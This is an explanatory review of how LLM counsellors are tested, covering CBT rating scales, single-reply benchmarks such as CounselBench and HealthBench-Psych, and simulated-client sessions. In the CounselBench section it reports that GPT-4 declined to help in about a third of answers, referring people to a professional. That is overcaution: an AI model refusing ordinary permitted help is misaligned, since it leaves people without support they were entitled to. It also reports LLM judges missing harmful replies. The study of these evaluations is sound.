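# How LLM Therapists Are Tested, and Whether the Scores Measure Counselling Competence

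## What counselling skill is and how it is scored

In counselling and psychotherapy, a counsellor talks with a client, typically for 30 to 60 minutes at a time, and tries to relieve distress or help the client change something. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now hold conversations of that length, and many people already talk to them about their troubles. In response, researchers have begun testing LLMs as counsellors. They prompt or train a model to act as a counsellor (an LLM counsellor, or "LLM therapist" in many papers) and have it answer a client or conduct a session. They then grade the result, often on scales that psychologists devised for human therapists, but it is less clear than it seems what these grades measure.

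In an invented exchange, a client writes, "I missed work again on Tuesday. I don't know what's wrong with me." One counsellor answers, "I'm so sorry, that sounds really hard, and I'm glad you told me. Try putting your alarm across the room tonight, and send your manager a short note so it doesn't hang over you." Another answers, "When you realised on Tuesday that you weren't going in, what did that mean to you?"

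Most readers would probably find the reply about the alarm kinder, because it acknowledges the distress and offers something to do the same day. Grades for empathy, helpfulness, warmth or fluency are conversational scores, which describe how the words read. A rater who knows that the counsellor is meant to deliver cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a structured treatment that works on unhelpful thoughts and behaviour, can also check whether the reply contains anything CBT prescribes, as the question about meaning does. *The Structure of Competence* (Goldberg, Baldwin and colleagues, 2020) calls this adherence and distinguishes it from competence, which is how skilfully a therapist carries out the prescribed parts and adapts them to the client. A counsellor who automatically asked "what did that mean to you?" after every message would adhere well but show little competence. Neither reply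 shows the outcome, such as whether the client is back at work and less unhappy three months later, which is separate from both adherence and competence.

A reader cannot tell from the exchange alone which counsellor is more competent. Advice about an alarm may be right for someone too depressed to get out of bed, or for a client who has already spent weeks discussing what missing work means. Iftikhar, Ransom and colleagues (2024) similarly argue in *Therapy as an NLP Task* that a response, a session and a series of sessions are different things to grade, and that a high grade for an isolated response is weak evidence about the session.

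Huang, Chbeir and colleagues (2026) object in *TherapyGym* that many evaluations grade generic traits such as empathy and fluency without tying them to anything that clinical research has validated. This is a fair complaint about loose definitions, but empathy is still worth scoring, since the standard scale for CBT also gives marks for it. That scale differs from the generic evaluations in what a rater has to see before giving those marks.

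### Beliefs, and why clients seldom state them

CBT starts from the idea that distress depends heavily on how people interpret events. It describes beliefs in three layers. Automatic thoughts are what crosses someone's mind in a particular situation. Beneath them are intermediate beliefs, the rules and assumptions a person lives by. The deepest layer is core beliefs, which are convictions about oneself, other people or the world. Therapists put the layers together in a cognitive conceptualization diagram (CCD), which has eight parts. Four describe a particular occasion: the situation, the automatic thought, the emotion and the behaviour. The other four are the client's relevant history, core beliefs, intermediate beliefs and coping strategies.

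*Can You Share Your Story?* (Kim, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) prints a completed example from the expert-written diagrams behind MindVoyager, its test of whether LLM counsellors can uncover such beliefs. The man in the example missed his alarm and woke late for work. He thought, "My whole day is written off now", and saw no point in doing anything. He felt angry and irritated, called in sick, got drunk in the morning and had a fight with his girlfriend. The rest of the diagram explains why he reacted so strongly. He has a history of substance abuse and has been through rehab, and his core belief is "I am out of control". This leads to the intermediate belief that nothing he does can change his situation, and he copes by keeping away from his family, where he expects negativity and conflict. Someone else would just be annoyed at being late, but he takes the missed alarm as more proof that he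 is out of control.

For the client who wrote about Tuesday, moving the alarm deals with the situation, and he may well feel grateful for the suggestion. But he still holds the belief, which can affect him again after the next missed payment or broken promise, so a CBT therapist wants to find it.

A client is unlikely to state his core belief outright. Young and Beck (1980), in *Cognitive Therapy Scale Rating Manual*, observe that patients can often identify their automatic thoughts, but that the underlying assumptions are "far less accessible" and most people are unaware of their own "rulebooks". Those assumptions belong to the intermediate layer, so core beliefs are presumably even harder to identify. Three counselling experts whom Kim and colleagues consulted gave more everyday reasons: real clients are confused, have never thought about the question, or do not know where to start, and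 even those who know themselves well struggle to give a detailed account. A client may also know what he believes but not want to tell a stranger.

Finding the belief therefore takes technique, and Young and Beck describe several methods. The therapist asks a series of questions about the possible reasons for an emotional reaction. If that fails, imagery may work. In their example, a patient wants to run away whenever he enters a bowling alley but cannot say why. The therapist has him close his eyes and describe walking in, and he realizes he is thinking that everyone will laugh when they see how badly he plays. The therapist can also act out a scene with the patient, or stop when the patient's mood visibly shifts and ask what he was thinking just before. If the patient cannot identify a thought, the therapist asks what the event meant to him. One man cried whenever he argued with his girlfriend,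 and his therapist learned through questioning that he had always taken any argument as the end of a relationship.

To identify the rules underlying a patient's thoughts, the therapist listens for themes that recur across situations, reads back several thoughts the patient has voiced on different occasions, and asks what general rule connects them. If the patient cannot find one, the therapist may propose a rule and ask whether it "rings true".

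Young and Beck are stricter about automatic thoughts. They warn against "clairvoyance", which is supplying a thought the patient has not mentioned. A wrong guess can lead the session in an unproductive direction, and even a right one doesn't teach the patient to catch such thoughts at home. They allow the therapist to offer a choice of several plausible thoughts only when other methods have failed. This matters for test design because an LLM that reads two messages and correctly declares "you believe you are out of control" has inferred the thought without helping the client learn to identify it. The client's agreement is also a weak check, because depressed patients, as Young and Beck note, often indicate understanding simply out of compliance.

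This part of the work is generally called exploration. Client and counsellor together uncover experiences, feelings and patterns of thought, including ones the client has not put into words. Kim and colleagues treat it as the foundational stage in every school of counselling, but not every school looks for a core belief. A person-centred counsellor follows the client's feelings and largely leaves the direction to the client. A psychodynamic therapist may look for old conflicts that recur in present relationships and interpret them, which is close to what Young and Beck tell cognitive therapists to avoid. Failing to reach "I am out of control" is therefore a shortcoming in CBT but may not be one in other schools. Even within CBT the timing varies. Young and Beck place most of the work on assumptions in the later stages of treatment, and they think behavioural goals are likely to be more useful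 in early sessions and for severe depression. If a test allows one session and requires the counsellor to reach the core belief, it requires more than many good therapists would attempt.

### The instruments

The main measure of skill in CBT is Young and Beck's Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale (CTRS), which some studies call the Cognitive Therapy Scale. Goldberg and colleagues describe it as the most widely used observer-rated measure of its kind. On the Beck Institute's form, *Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale (CTRS)* (2021), a rater scores each of 11 items from 0 to 6, for a maximum of 66. Six items cover general therapeutic skills (agenda, feedback, understanding, interpersonal effectiveness, collaboration and pacing). The other five are more specific to CBT (guided discovery, focus on key cognitions or behaviours, strategy for change, application of techniques, and homework). The usual threshold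 for competence is a total of 40, though *An evaluation of the effect of an educational intervention*, a trial of CBT training for Australian social workers, used 39.

The CTRS's score descriptions show how a rater would judge the two replies about missing work. Under "understanding", a therapist who can rephrase what the patient explicitly said but repeatedly misses subtler communication earns a 2. To earn a 4, the therapist must grasp the patient's "internal reality". Under "focus on key cognitions", a therapist who uses suitable techniques to draw out thoughts but finds no useful focus earns a 2, and a 6 requires a focus on the thoughts most relevant to the problem. The rater therefore also needs a theory of the patient, and Young and Beck ask raters to compare the therapist's choice of focus with their own. The CTRS thus covers exploration, but it deliberately leaves out outcome, and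 raters scoring strategy and technique must ignore whether any change occurred.

The CTRS separates adherence from competence less clearly. *Cognitive Therapy Scale*, the British revision by Blackburn, James and colleagues (2001), gives a 0 when the therapist did not adhere to that aspect of therapy and a 6 for adherence with very high skill. A middling mark could therefore mean that the therapist delivered only part of a component, or delivered all of it clumsily. Versions also differ, so "scored on the CTRS" can mean rather different things. *Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale-Revised*, by Miller (2022) for the Beck Institute, keeps the 11 topics but scores each from 0 to 3, largely through yes-or-no questions, and sets the pass mark at 22 out of 33. On that version, a therapist who reflects the client's statements throughout the session earns a 2 for understanding, which is the average needed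 to pass. Attention to the client's emotional state counts only towards the 3.

Using the scale properly takes a lot of work. The 31 raters in the study by Goldberg and colleagues were doctoral-level experts who first had to match reference scores to within a point, on every item, for five recordings in a row. Earlier studies cited by Goldberg and colleagues put agreement between raters at .59 and .84, where 1 would be perfect. Their own study analysed 1,264 sessions by 413 community therapists in CBT training, who scored higher on interpersonal effectiveness (3.96 on average) than on applying CBT techniques (2.33). When the analysis compared sessions by the same therapist, the items fell into three groups, covering session structure, CBT skills and relationship skills. When it compared therapists' average scores, the items formed a single dimension. That dimension may reflect general ability,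 but it may also partly reflect the halo effect, in which a good overall impression raises every mark. Young and Beck call this the most serious problem they saw in raters. Goldberg and colleagues could not separate the two explanations because each session had only one rater.

The other common instruments are questionnaires filled in by the client or counsellor. The Working Alliance Inventory (WAI) measures the therapeutic alliance, meaning the bond between client and counsellor and their agreement on goals and tasks. According to *Patients' care dependency in mental health care*, the original has 36 items and comes in patient and therapist versions. The short revised form has 12 items, four each for bond, goals and tasks, and *Whose alliance shapes whose appraisal?* quotes one from the client version, "I feel that ___ appreciates me", where the blank stands for the therapist's name.

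Researchers often measure empathy with the empathic understanding subscale of the Barrett-Lennard Relationship Inventory. Clients rate statements such as "My therapist usually sensed or realized what I was feeling", as worded in *Interpersonal Synchrony During a Client–Therapist Role‐Play Interaction*. Therapists complete a parallel form about the empathy they believe they conveyed, and their ratings may differ from the client's. Observers can also rate empathy. *Formality in psychotherapy* used a nine-item scale on which raters watch a video and judge, among other things, how the therapist's voice adapts to the client's mood. That item has no obvious counterpart in a text chat.

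The Positive and Negative Affect Schedule (PANAS) is a mood questionnaire with separate scales for positive and negative affect. *Development and Validation of Brief Measures of Positive and Negative Affect* (Watson, Clark and Tellegen, 1988) separated them because the two are relatively independent, so a person can become less upset without becoming more cheerful. Each scale has ten items scored from 1 to 5, so its total ranges from 10 to 50. Mood overlaps only partly with illness. Brandeis University lists correlations with a standard depression questionnaire of .65 for negative affect and −.29 for positive affect. A session that reaches a painful belief could also easily leave a client feeling worse that evening but better off a month later.

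### Who fills them in

Benchmarks for LLM counsellors keep these names but change the respondents. They usually replace the person seeking help with a simulated client, a language model instructed to play one. The idea comes from medical education, where actors portray patients. The Australian trial, for example, trained three actors to play the same mildly depressed woman. In *Towards a Client-Centered Assessment of LLM Therapists by Client Simulation*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2024) replace actors because they are expensive, long portrayals of distress can harm them, an untested model might say something damaging to them, and no actor behaves identically with two counsellors. Benchmarks also often replace the expert rater with an LLM judge, a language model that scores a reply or transcript against a rubric.

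Benchmark designers also shorten and combine the scales. *CACTUS* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) uses six of the 11 CTRS items and a modified PANAS. *CARE-Bench* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) combines the WAI and the Barrett-Lennard subscale with a scale of general counselling skills.

| Instrument | With human clients | In LLM benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| CTRS | Trained experts, from a recorded session | An LLM judge (Lee and colleagues); an LLM judge, checked against two licensed practitioners (Huang and colleagues) |
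| WAI | The client, the therapist or both | The simulated client (ClientCAST, by Wang and colleagues); an LLM judge (CARE-Bench, by Wang and colleagues) |
| Barrett-Lennard empathy subscale | The client; the therapist on a parallel form | An LLM judge (CARE-Bench) |
| PANAS | The person whose mood it is | A language model, on the simulated client's behalf, before and after the session (Lee and colleagues) |

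When a language model scores a session on the CTRS, it replaces another outside observer, so anyone can compare its scores with an expert's. The questionnaires are harder to adapt because only the client knows whether he felt appreciated. A language model answering as a simulated client estimates what such a person would report, and a judge filling in the WAI from a transcript records an observer's impression of the conversation. Either might still be informative, but the evidence that psychologists have gathered on the WAI with people does not extend to WAI scores obtained this way.

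A counselling score needs predictive validity, which is how well it predicts something that matters outside the test, in this case skill with real clients or their improvement. Agreement with experts does not establish this. An LLM judge could exactly reproduce a clinician's CTRS marks, but if those marks did not predict which clients recover, the judge's would not either. The same concern applies to scores for human therapists. Goldberg and colleagues note that research has found no consistent link between therapists' adherence or competence and treatment outcomes.

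## Single replies rated by experts, users and rubrics

The simplest way to test an LLM counsellor is to give it one message and grade its reply. The message may be a real forum post or one that a researcher made up. Sometimes it comes at the end of a stub, a few turns of conversation that the tested model took no part in. The graders may be clinicians, ordinary readers or an LLM judge with a list of criteria. The test ends with the reply, so the graders never see how the client responds or whether he acts on any advice.

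Some earlier tests were multiple-choice, so the model did not have to write a reply to a client. Nguyen, Taher and colleagues (2024) collected 1,612 questions about 138 cases from mock versions of a US licensing exam for counsellors for their paper *Do Large Language Models Align with Core Mental Health Counseling Competencies?* GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model at the time, got 78% right, above a typical pass mark of 63%. One question asks which tool to use for assessing a client's current functioning, and the answer is a standard depression questionnaire. Only 23 questions concern what the exam's designers call core counselling attributes, the behaviour and dispositions of effective counsellors, and this was one of the areas where the models struggled. It is also unclear what many of the questions test, because two psychiatrists who sorted them by competency agreed on only 845. The Stanford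 AI Lab criticises medical exams of this kind for mostly testing factual recall.

### CounselBench

In *CounselBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2025), professionals graded free-text answers written by models. The 100 questions came from CounselChat, a public forum where verified therapists answer anonymous posts, with five from each of 20 topics such as depression, parenting and domestic violence. GPT-4, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Meta's Llama 3.3, all now well out of date, answered every question. The fourth answer to each was the human therapist's answer that forum users had voted highest. All the forum posts predate ChatGPT.

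One hundred mental health professionals in the United States each graded 20 answers, giving 2,000 evaluations, five for each answer. They did not know who had written each answer or that some came from language models. They scored overall quality, empathy, specificity (how well the answer fits this person's circumstances), factual consistency and toxicity, which here includes dismissive or stigmatising language. They also marked whether the answer gave medical advice, which Li and colleagues define as therapeutic or diagnostic guidance that only a licensed professional should provide.

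| Author of the answer | Overall (1–5) | Empathy (1–5) | Specificity (1–5) | Factual consistency (1–4) | Toxicity (1–5, lower is better) | Raters who saw medical advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 4.29 | 4.22 | 4.63 | 3.70 | 1.36 | 14% |
| GPT-4 | 3.28 | 3.37 | 3.46 | 3.53 | 1.78 | 7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.26 | 2.76 | 3.50 | 3.52 | 1.64 | 8% |
| Online human therapists | 2.60 | 2.72 | 3.29 | 2.92 | 2.56 | 17% |

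Llama scored 1.69 points higher than the therapists overall, and the professional raters agreed well with one another. The therapists, however, were writing informal posts to strangers on a public forum, which is quite different from talking to a client in their office. Their low marks are still surprising, because Li and colleagues had picked the answers that forum users liked best.

Raters liked Llama's answers best of the four, but they saw improper medical advice in them about twice as often as in GPT-4's. They saw it most often in the human therapists' answers. GPT-4's rate was lower partly because in about a third of its answers it declined to help and recommended a professional.

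GPT-4 occasionally recommended specific medications, which is plainly improper advice in a reply to an anonymous post. But CounselBench's raters also flagged suggestions of CBT or mindfulness, saying that such techniques need tailoring and oversight. That objection is reasonable when the writer knows only a paragraph about the person. It would make little sense in the sixth session of a course of CBT, and the CTRS gives marks for applying techniques. The same sentence could therefore count as a safety failure in CounselBench and as competent practice on the CTRS.

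Li and colleagues then tried to provoke failures. Ten of the professionals each wrote 12 realistic questions, two for each of six faults found in the first part: naming a medication, suggesting a therapy technique, speculating about symptoms, being judgmental, being apathetic and making unsupported assumptions. Nine models answered all 120 questions, and five other practitioners checked each answer for the fault its question was meant to provoke.

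GPT-5, the newest model in the group, suggested therapy techniques in 85% of its answers to the questions designed to elicit them. It named medications in 47%, while no other model exceeded 10%. It made unsupported assumptions in only 15%, the lowest rate of the nine, and was judgmental in 5%. The much older GPT-3.5 Turbo seldom speculated about symptoms but came across as apathetic in 70% of its answers to the questions that tested for apathy. With only 20 questions per fault, 5% is a single answer, so small differences between models mean little. The larger differences suggest that GPT-5 had become more attentive but also readier to act as a clinician, and a single quality score would hide this.

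### What the LLM judges missed

Expert ratings are slow and expensive to collect. The median rater in CounselBench spent 82 minutes on 20 answers. Li and colleagues therefore tested whether language models could replace the expert raters, and gave nine models the same answers and questions as the experts.

Most of the LLM judges marked more generously than the experts. They often gave the models' answers perfect or near-perfect marks for factual consistency, and all gave the lowest possible toxicity scores, even where experts had found something harmful or inappropriate. Li and colleagues also asked the judges to pick out the offending sentences, and compared their choices with the sentences that at least two experts flagged. Most judges found none of the toxic or incorrect sentences. Some caught a few instances of medical advice, but none did so reliably.

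Li and colleagues also point out that every LLM judge ranked Gemini above GPT-4 for overall quality, whereas the experts ranked Gemini last of the three models. But the experts' averages were nearly equal, at 3.26 for Gemini and 3.28 for GPT-4, so this disagreement is weak evidence against the LLM judges. The harmful sentences that the LLM judges missed matter more, because they show that the judges can't be relied on to find such sentences. Generous scoring alone could still rank the models correctly.

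The judges had an easier task with the deliberately difficult questions, where they made a yes-or-no decision about one defined fault and had an example to guide them. The eight models tested as judges each agreed with the experts between 63% and 74% of the time. But only about 26% of the answers contained the fault, averaged over all models and faults, so answering "no" every time would also have been right about 74% of the time. The F1 score is a better measure here because both missed faults and false alarms lower it. The best judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 0.50 out of a possible 1.

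These judges are also old now, and newer ones may well do better. But the result shows why an LLM judge's high safety scores need checking against clinicians' ratings before anyone relies on them, particularly when the replies are pleasant to read.

### Replies that match or beat the therapist's

As in CounselBench, a model did well in a study by Hatch and colleagues (2025) in *PLOS Mental Health*. In that study, 830 people read replies to couple-therapy vignettes, some written by therapists and some by ChatGPT. They could rarely tell which was which, and they generally rated ChatGPT's replies higher on key principles of psychotherapy. ChatGPT's replies also tended to be longer, which left more room for sympathy and suggestions. The readers were judging someone else's marriage, and a couple in the middle of a quarrel might want something different from a reply.

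Clinicians gave a more even verdict in a study of internet-based CBT, in which patients work through material online and therapists support them, largely in writing. *Large Language Models as a New Tool for Therapists* (Lamm, 2026) used five invented messages from patients with functional somatic disorder, a condition of persistent physical symptoms that no other diagnosis explains better. Each message had one reply from a psychologist experienced in the treatment and one from a language model with a shortened treatment protocol in its prompt. The 54 raters were practising psychologists and doctors who had treated the disorder or delivered this form of CBT, and they did not know who had written each reply.

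On a scale from 1 to 5, the model's replies averaged 4.00 for overall quality and the psychologists' 3.96. The model scored slightly lower on helpfulness, at 3.85 against 3.93, and both scored 4.13 on adherence to the treatment protocol. The largest gap was in empathy, where the model scored 4.31 and the psychologists 4.08. Lamm had predicted that the model would score higher on both empathy and overall quality, but the difference in overall quality is far too small to support that part of the prediction.

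The model's result is respectable given its constraints. The study used the first reply to each message from Llama 3.1, a 2024 model compressed to run on two consumer graphics cards so that patient data could stay in the clinic. The psychologists took a median of 18 minutes. They wrote in Danish, and the translator kept their errors and idioms where possible, which may have made their replies less polished and easier to recognise as human. Raters correctly identified 79% of the human replies and 63% of the model's, so the blinding was only partly successful, and clinicians may score a reply differently if they suspect a machine wrote it.

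A more basic limitation is that all 54 clinicians read the same ten replies. Adding raters gives a more precise average opinion of those ten texts, but little evidence about the quality of replies to other messages. The written comments are more informative about skill. Raters found the model's replies polished, but also generic and at times excessively empathetic, and Lamm concludes that they were sometimes not challenging enough. The model could score highest on the empathy item even though some raters found it too empathetic, because a scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" that a reply is empathetic can't record excess empathy.

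Models did less well when the task called for more clinical reasoning. In *AI meets psychology*, Tan, Cervin and colleagues (2025) gave seven models three cases and 12 prompts about understanding the client, planning treatment and carrying it out, and five experienced clinical psychologists rated the answers. The models were better at structured tasks, such as setting goals and session length, than at forming an overall understanding of a case or implementing a treatment, and no model was consistently good. The psychologists preferred answers that showed some humility and treated therapy as collaborative. This task is closer to counselling competence than writing a warm reply to a forum post, but the models only had to describe collaboration, without working with a client.

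### Grading against a rubric

The answer to a question like "How empathetic is this reply?" depends heavily on the rater's judgement. A rubric replaces the question with a list of specific things a reply should or should not do, each worth a number of points. The best-known example in health is OpenAI's HealthBench, which contains 5,000 conversations. The model answers the user's last message in each conversation, and physicians wrote a separate rubric for each one (HTN, *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems*, 2025). The rubrics contain 48,562 criteria in total, and the project involved 262 physicians (Fierce Healthcare, *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*).

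An LLM judge reads the conversation and decides whether the reply meets each criterion. The score is the points earned, minus any points for undesirable behaviour, divided by the total positive points available.

Suppose a rubric for the message about missing work gave 3 points for acknowledging the client's distress, 5 for asking an open question about that day and 2 for mentioning a doctor if the problem continues. The reply about the alarm would score 0.3 because it only acknowledges the distress. The reply that asks what missing work meant would score 0.5. If the 5 points were for a practical suggestion instead, the alarm reply would score 0.8 and the question would score 0. Rubric scores are easier to check than a general impression, but they depend on what the rubric's writer decided beforehand was good counselling.

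HealthBench does not label its conversations by medical specialty, so a high score does not show how well a model handles mental health. Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) extracted the mental health conversations to create *HealthBench-Psych*. A language model screened all 5,000 conversations, and three licensed clinicians reviewed the ones it selected, mixed with some it had rejected, without being told which were which. A second round recovered some that the first had missed, bringing the total to 610. Twenty models answered these conversations, and three LLM judges from different companies graded every answer.

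Five models tied for the lead: Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 (0.627), OpenAI's GPT-5.5 (0.624), Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 (0.620), xAI's Grok 4.5 (0.612) and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (0.610). Their scores did not differ significantly after correction for multiple comparisons. GPT-3.5 Turbo came last with 0.176, so the test can distinguish old models from new ones but can't rank the best ones. Newer models did not always score higher. Kimi K3 scored 0.568, clearly below its predecessor, and Flathers and colleagues found smaller drops in the OpenAI and Anthropic lines. They conclude that the quality of mental-health conversation does not automatically improve as models advance. Alternatively, the newer models may have scored lower because they write shorter answers, which meet fewer criteria.

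The three language-model judges ranked the models in almost the same order, although Gemini 2.5 Flash graded more leniently than the other two. This is encouraging after CounselBench, and the narrow yes-or-no criteria probably help. But the clinicians only chose which conversations to include and did not grade the answers, so the agreement is only among language models.

The 610 conversations may also contain little counselling. The largest category is mental health around pregnancy and birth, with 112 conversations, and another 69 concern psychiatric medication. Some of the messages come from clinicians asking about patient care. Many of the people asking want information and should get a full and accurate answer. Models' scores on the subset also track their overall HealthBench scores. With the same judge, GPT-4.1 scored 0.483 on the mental-health conversations, and its published score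 for all of HealthBench is 0.48. The two scores would probably differ more if answering the mental-health questions took a distinct skill.

OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (23 September 2026) describes an open benchmark that the company developed with more than 80 licensed mental health experts. OpenAI argues that most earlier evaluations concentrated on emergencies and used broad, predefined criteria, so they poorly covered everyday matters such as a difficult relationship or ordinary stress. It wants replies in such conversations to be accurate, show practical judgment and respect people's agency.

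According to an automatically generated news item, DoNews' *OpenAI发布心理健康对话基准MentalHealthBench* (2026), the benchmark contains 1,215 synthetic conversations in 19 languages and involved clinicians from 22 countries. It has 5,262 weighted criteria, or a little over four per conversation if each criterion belongs to only one. The conversations range from non-acute to urgent, and the users include teenagers and people caring for someone else. This range matches what people bring to a counsellor better than a set weighted so heavily towards medication questions. However, the conversations are synthetic, and it is harder to write a yes-or-no criterion for respecting someone's agency than for warning about a drug interaction.

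A rubric for counselling skill would ideally reward asking before advising. HealthBench partly does this, since one of its tags for conversational behaviour, "context-seeking", covers asking for information the user has left out. In a medical conversation, this usually means asking for facts that improve the advice, such as how long a symptom has lasted or what dose someone takes. A counsellor who asks "What did that mean to you?" has a different purpose, since the client may not know the answer until he tries to give one. Flathers and colleagues also combine all the criteria into one score per model, so a model could reach the leading group by giving thorough information and seldom asking anything. None of CounselBench's six dimensions rewards asking a question in itself.

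### The client's next message

Li and colleagues defend the single reply as realistic. On forums and some messaging services, people often get one answer and little follow-up, and for some of them this is their main support. The reply is then the whole service, so it is right to grade it on its own. A single reply can also do harm, and experts can tell from it whether the tone is dismissive, the facts are right and the writer has recommended a drug to a stranger.

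Sessions differ from single replies because counselling adapts as it goes on, as the abstract of *Can LLMs Move Beyond Short Exchanges to Realistic Therapy Conversations?* points out. The reasons for low marks in CounselBench suggest how the single-reply format might distort the grades. Among Llama's few poorly rated answers, the most common complaint (67%) was that it generalised or made assumptions without enough context. For GPT-4 it was unconstructive feedback (49%), such as feedback that was unclear or gave the person nothing to act on. In a conversation, a counsellor can avoid both problems by asking first and advising later, but a counsellor who uses a single reply to ask a question avoids unfounded assumptions and offers nothing to act on. A rater who knows there will be no second message will probably prefer a reply that tries to do everything at once.

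Giving the model the start of a conversation only partly solves this problem. In HealthBench, the model may see several earlier turns that it did not write, including questions the user has already answered, and it adds only one reply. A grader can see whether that reply uses what the user said, but not whether the model would have drawn out the same information itself.

Raters can't judge timing from a single reply, for a similar reason. "Could it be that you see yourself as out of control?" may be a good question in the eighth session, but as a reply to a first message it might frighten the client off. To judge the timing, a rater needs to know what came before the question and how the client responded to it.

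Rating a single reply also can't show how a counsellor responds to being wrong. The client might answer the question about Tuesday by saying that it meant nothing in particular and that he had been up all night with a sick child. A good counsellor would drop the idea of a hidden belief, at least for now, and ask about the child, while a poor one would keep looking for the belief. Both had written the same reply up to that point, so any fair grader would have given them the same mark.

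## Whole sessions with simulated clients: empathy, technique and symptom scores

Testing how a counsellor handles a whole session requires a client who can reply to each message. Since 2024, researchers have mostly used simulated clients. They give a language model a profile to act out, with details such as age, troubles, personality and family history. The model under test plays the counsellor, and the two exchange messages up to a set number of turns. An LLM judge then scores the transcript, and in some tests a model also fills in questionnaires on the client's behalf. No person has to take part in the session or the scoring, so a research group can run hundreds of sessions with every new model.

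Two projects from 2024 set the pattern for these tests. One is CounselingEval, which Lee and colleagues published alongside CACTUS, their collection of synthetic CBT conversations. CounselingEval has 450 simulated clients, each with an intake form, an opening message and a positive, neutral or negative attitude. GPT-3.5 Turbo played the clients, and GPT-4o scored the counsellor on six CTRS items. CAMEL, a small model that Lee and colleagues trained on CACTUS, scored 4.40 out of 6 for guided discovery, which means using questions to help clients reach their own insights. The same base model scored 2.90 and 2.35 when trained on two other datasets instead.

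CAMEL also scored 5.97 out of 6 for interpersonal effectiveness, while the human therapists in the study by Goldberg and colleagues averaged 3.96. This gap probably arose because GPT-4o marks more generously than trained experts and a client played by GPT-3.5 Turbo is easier to get along with than someone in distress. A small model from 2024 is unlikely to have been that much better with people than working therapists. Lee and colleagues also gave CAMEL an advantage by training it only on conversations that averaged at least 5 on six CTRS items. Three psychologists preferred CAMEL's sessions to a rival's because the rival tended to preach, but they found CAMEL's questions superficial and its exploration too impersonal, even though it had scored 4.40 for guided discovery.

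The other early test, ClientCAST by Wang and colleagues, focuses on the client's view of the session. They took transcripts of human counselling from public videos and had a model extract each client's problem, symptoms and personality. A model then played each client in a session with a new counsellor and, still in character, completed five questionnaires covering the session's outcome, the alliance and the client's feelings.

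Wang and colleagues also tried the questionnaires on the original human sessions. Of these, 213 were of high quality and 87 of low quality by the standards of motivational interviewing, a style of counselling that helps people find their own reasons to change. The simulated clients' answers on outcome and alliance clearly separated the good sessions from the poor ones, especially with the stronger client models, but their ratings of how positive they felt did not. Wang and colleagues consider this reasonable, because clients usually feel less positive in an exploratory session. If so, a benchmark that gives counsellors higher scores for improving the client's mood may give them lower scores for exploration.

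### How a client without symptoms gets better

CounselingEval gives a higher score when the client's mood improves. Lee and colleagues believe they were the first to use the PANAS with an AI client. A language model reads the intake form and estimates how the client would answer the 20 items before the session. It then uses the conversation to estimate the answers after the session. Because the client is simulated, the "improvement" is the difference between two estimates, not a change in anyone's mood.

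Suppose the client who missed work on Tuesday gets the advice about the alarm clock. In one version of the test, he is prompted to be open and cooperative, so he calls it a great idea and says he feels more hopeful. In another, he is prompted to doubt suggestions, and he replies that he already owns three alarm clocks. A model might fill in the questionnaire as follows (all numbers are invented).

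| PANAS item | Before | After, cooperative client | After, doubtful client |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guilty | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Ashamed | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Upset | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Seven other negative items | 15 | 12 | 15 |
| **Negative affect (10–50)** | **28** | **19** | **27** |
| Determined | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Interested | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Eight other positive items | 11 | 14 | 11 |
| **Positive affect (10–50)** | **14** | **22** | **15** |

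The counsellor gave both clients the same advice. Negative affect fell by 9 points in the cooperative client and by 1 in the doubtful one. On a benchmark with equal numbers of each, the average fall would be 5 points. If four clients in five were cooperative, the average for the same counsellor would be 7.4.

CounselingEval's results show a similar dependence. With clients prompted to have a positive attitude, CAMEL raised positive affect by 1.17 and lowered negative affect by 0.49. With negative clients, the changes were 0.65 and 0.10. Lee and colleagues treat this as a sign that the measure works, and willing clients may well benefit more from counselling. But the clients' attitudes can also change which counsellor looks better. CAMEL reduced negative affect more than its rival did in positive clients (0.49 against 0.34) but much less in negative ones (0.10 against 0.43).

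Their other argument for validity is that the simulated clients' average scores resemble those of human samples. The simulated clients averaged 28.4 for positive affect and 22.5 for negative affect, compared with 33.3 and 17.4 in people. Each average differs by more than two-thirds of a standard deviation, so the match is not especially close. Even a perfect match would only show that the model gives plausible answers, while a counselling score depends on whether those answers change for the right reasons.

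*Ψ-ARENA* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) prompts its simulated client to improve over the session. He is instructed to be guarded in rounds 1 to 7, to trust the counsellor more and gradually recognise the root of his distress in rounds 8 to 15, and to become emotionally steadier in rounds 16 to 25. GPT-4o then fills in a satisfaction scale as the client, including an item on feeling more accepting of himself and more optimistic. A client model that follows these instructions will be calmer by the end even if the counsellor is useless.

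Perhaps for this reason, the eight models that Zhu and colleagues tested got very similar client ratings, from 2.53 to 2.75 out of 4. The pass mark, a total above 42 out of 64, is just over 2.6 per item, in the middle of that range. Small differences in the ratings therefore led to pass rates from 43% to 72%.

Several later projects have kept the simulated PANAS. *DiaCBT* (2025) adapts the scoring prompts from CACTUS. In *CCD-CBT* (2026), language models infer the client's mood before and after the session from the dialogue and the client's belief diagram. *DMT-CBT* (2026) covers several sessions. Its prompt gives the model the previous result and tells it to pay particular attention to changes, so the model will probably report some.

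### MindEval and its strict judge

In *MindEval*, Pombal, D'Eon and colleagues (2025) left out symptom scores and relied on a judge with a detailed rubric. They work at Sword Health, which develops its own mental health models, and designed the test with clinical psychologists. Each of the 50 simulated clients has a four-paragraph backstory. The counsellor receives basic facts such as age, job, sleep and severity of symptoms, but not the backstory. A session lasts 20 turns, counting both sides, which takes about 20 minutes when a person plays the client. The judge then scores the counsellor from 1 to 6 on five axes: clinical competence, ethics, assessment and response, alliance, and faults typical of AI writing, such as robotic phrasing and empty validation.

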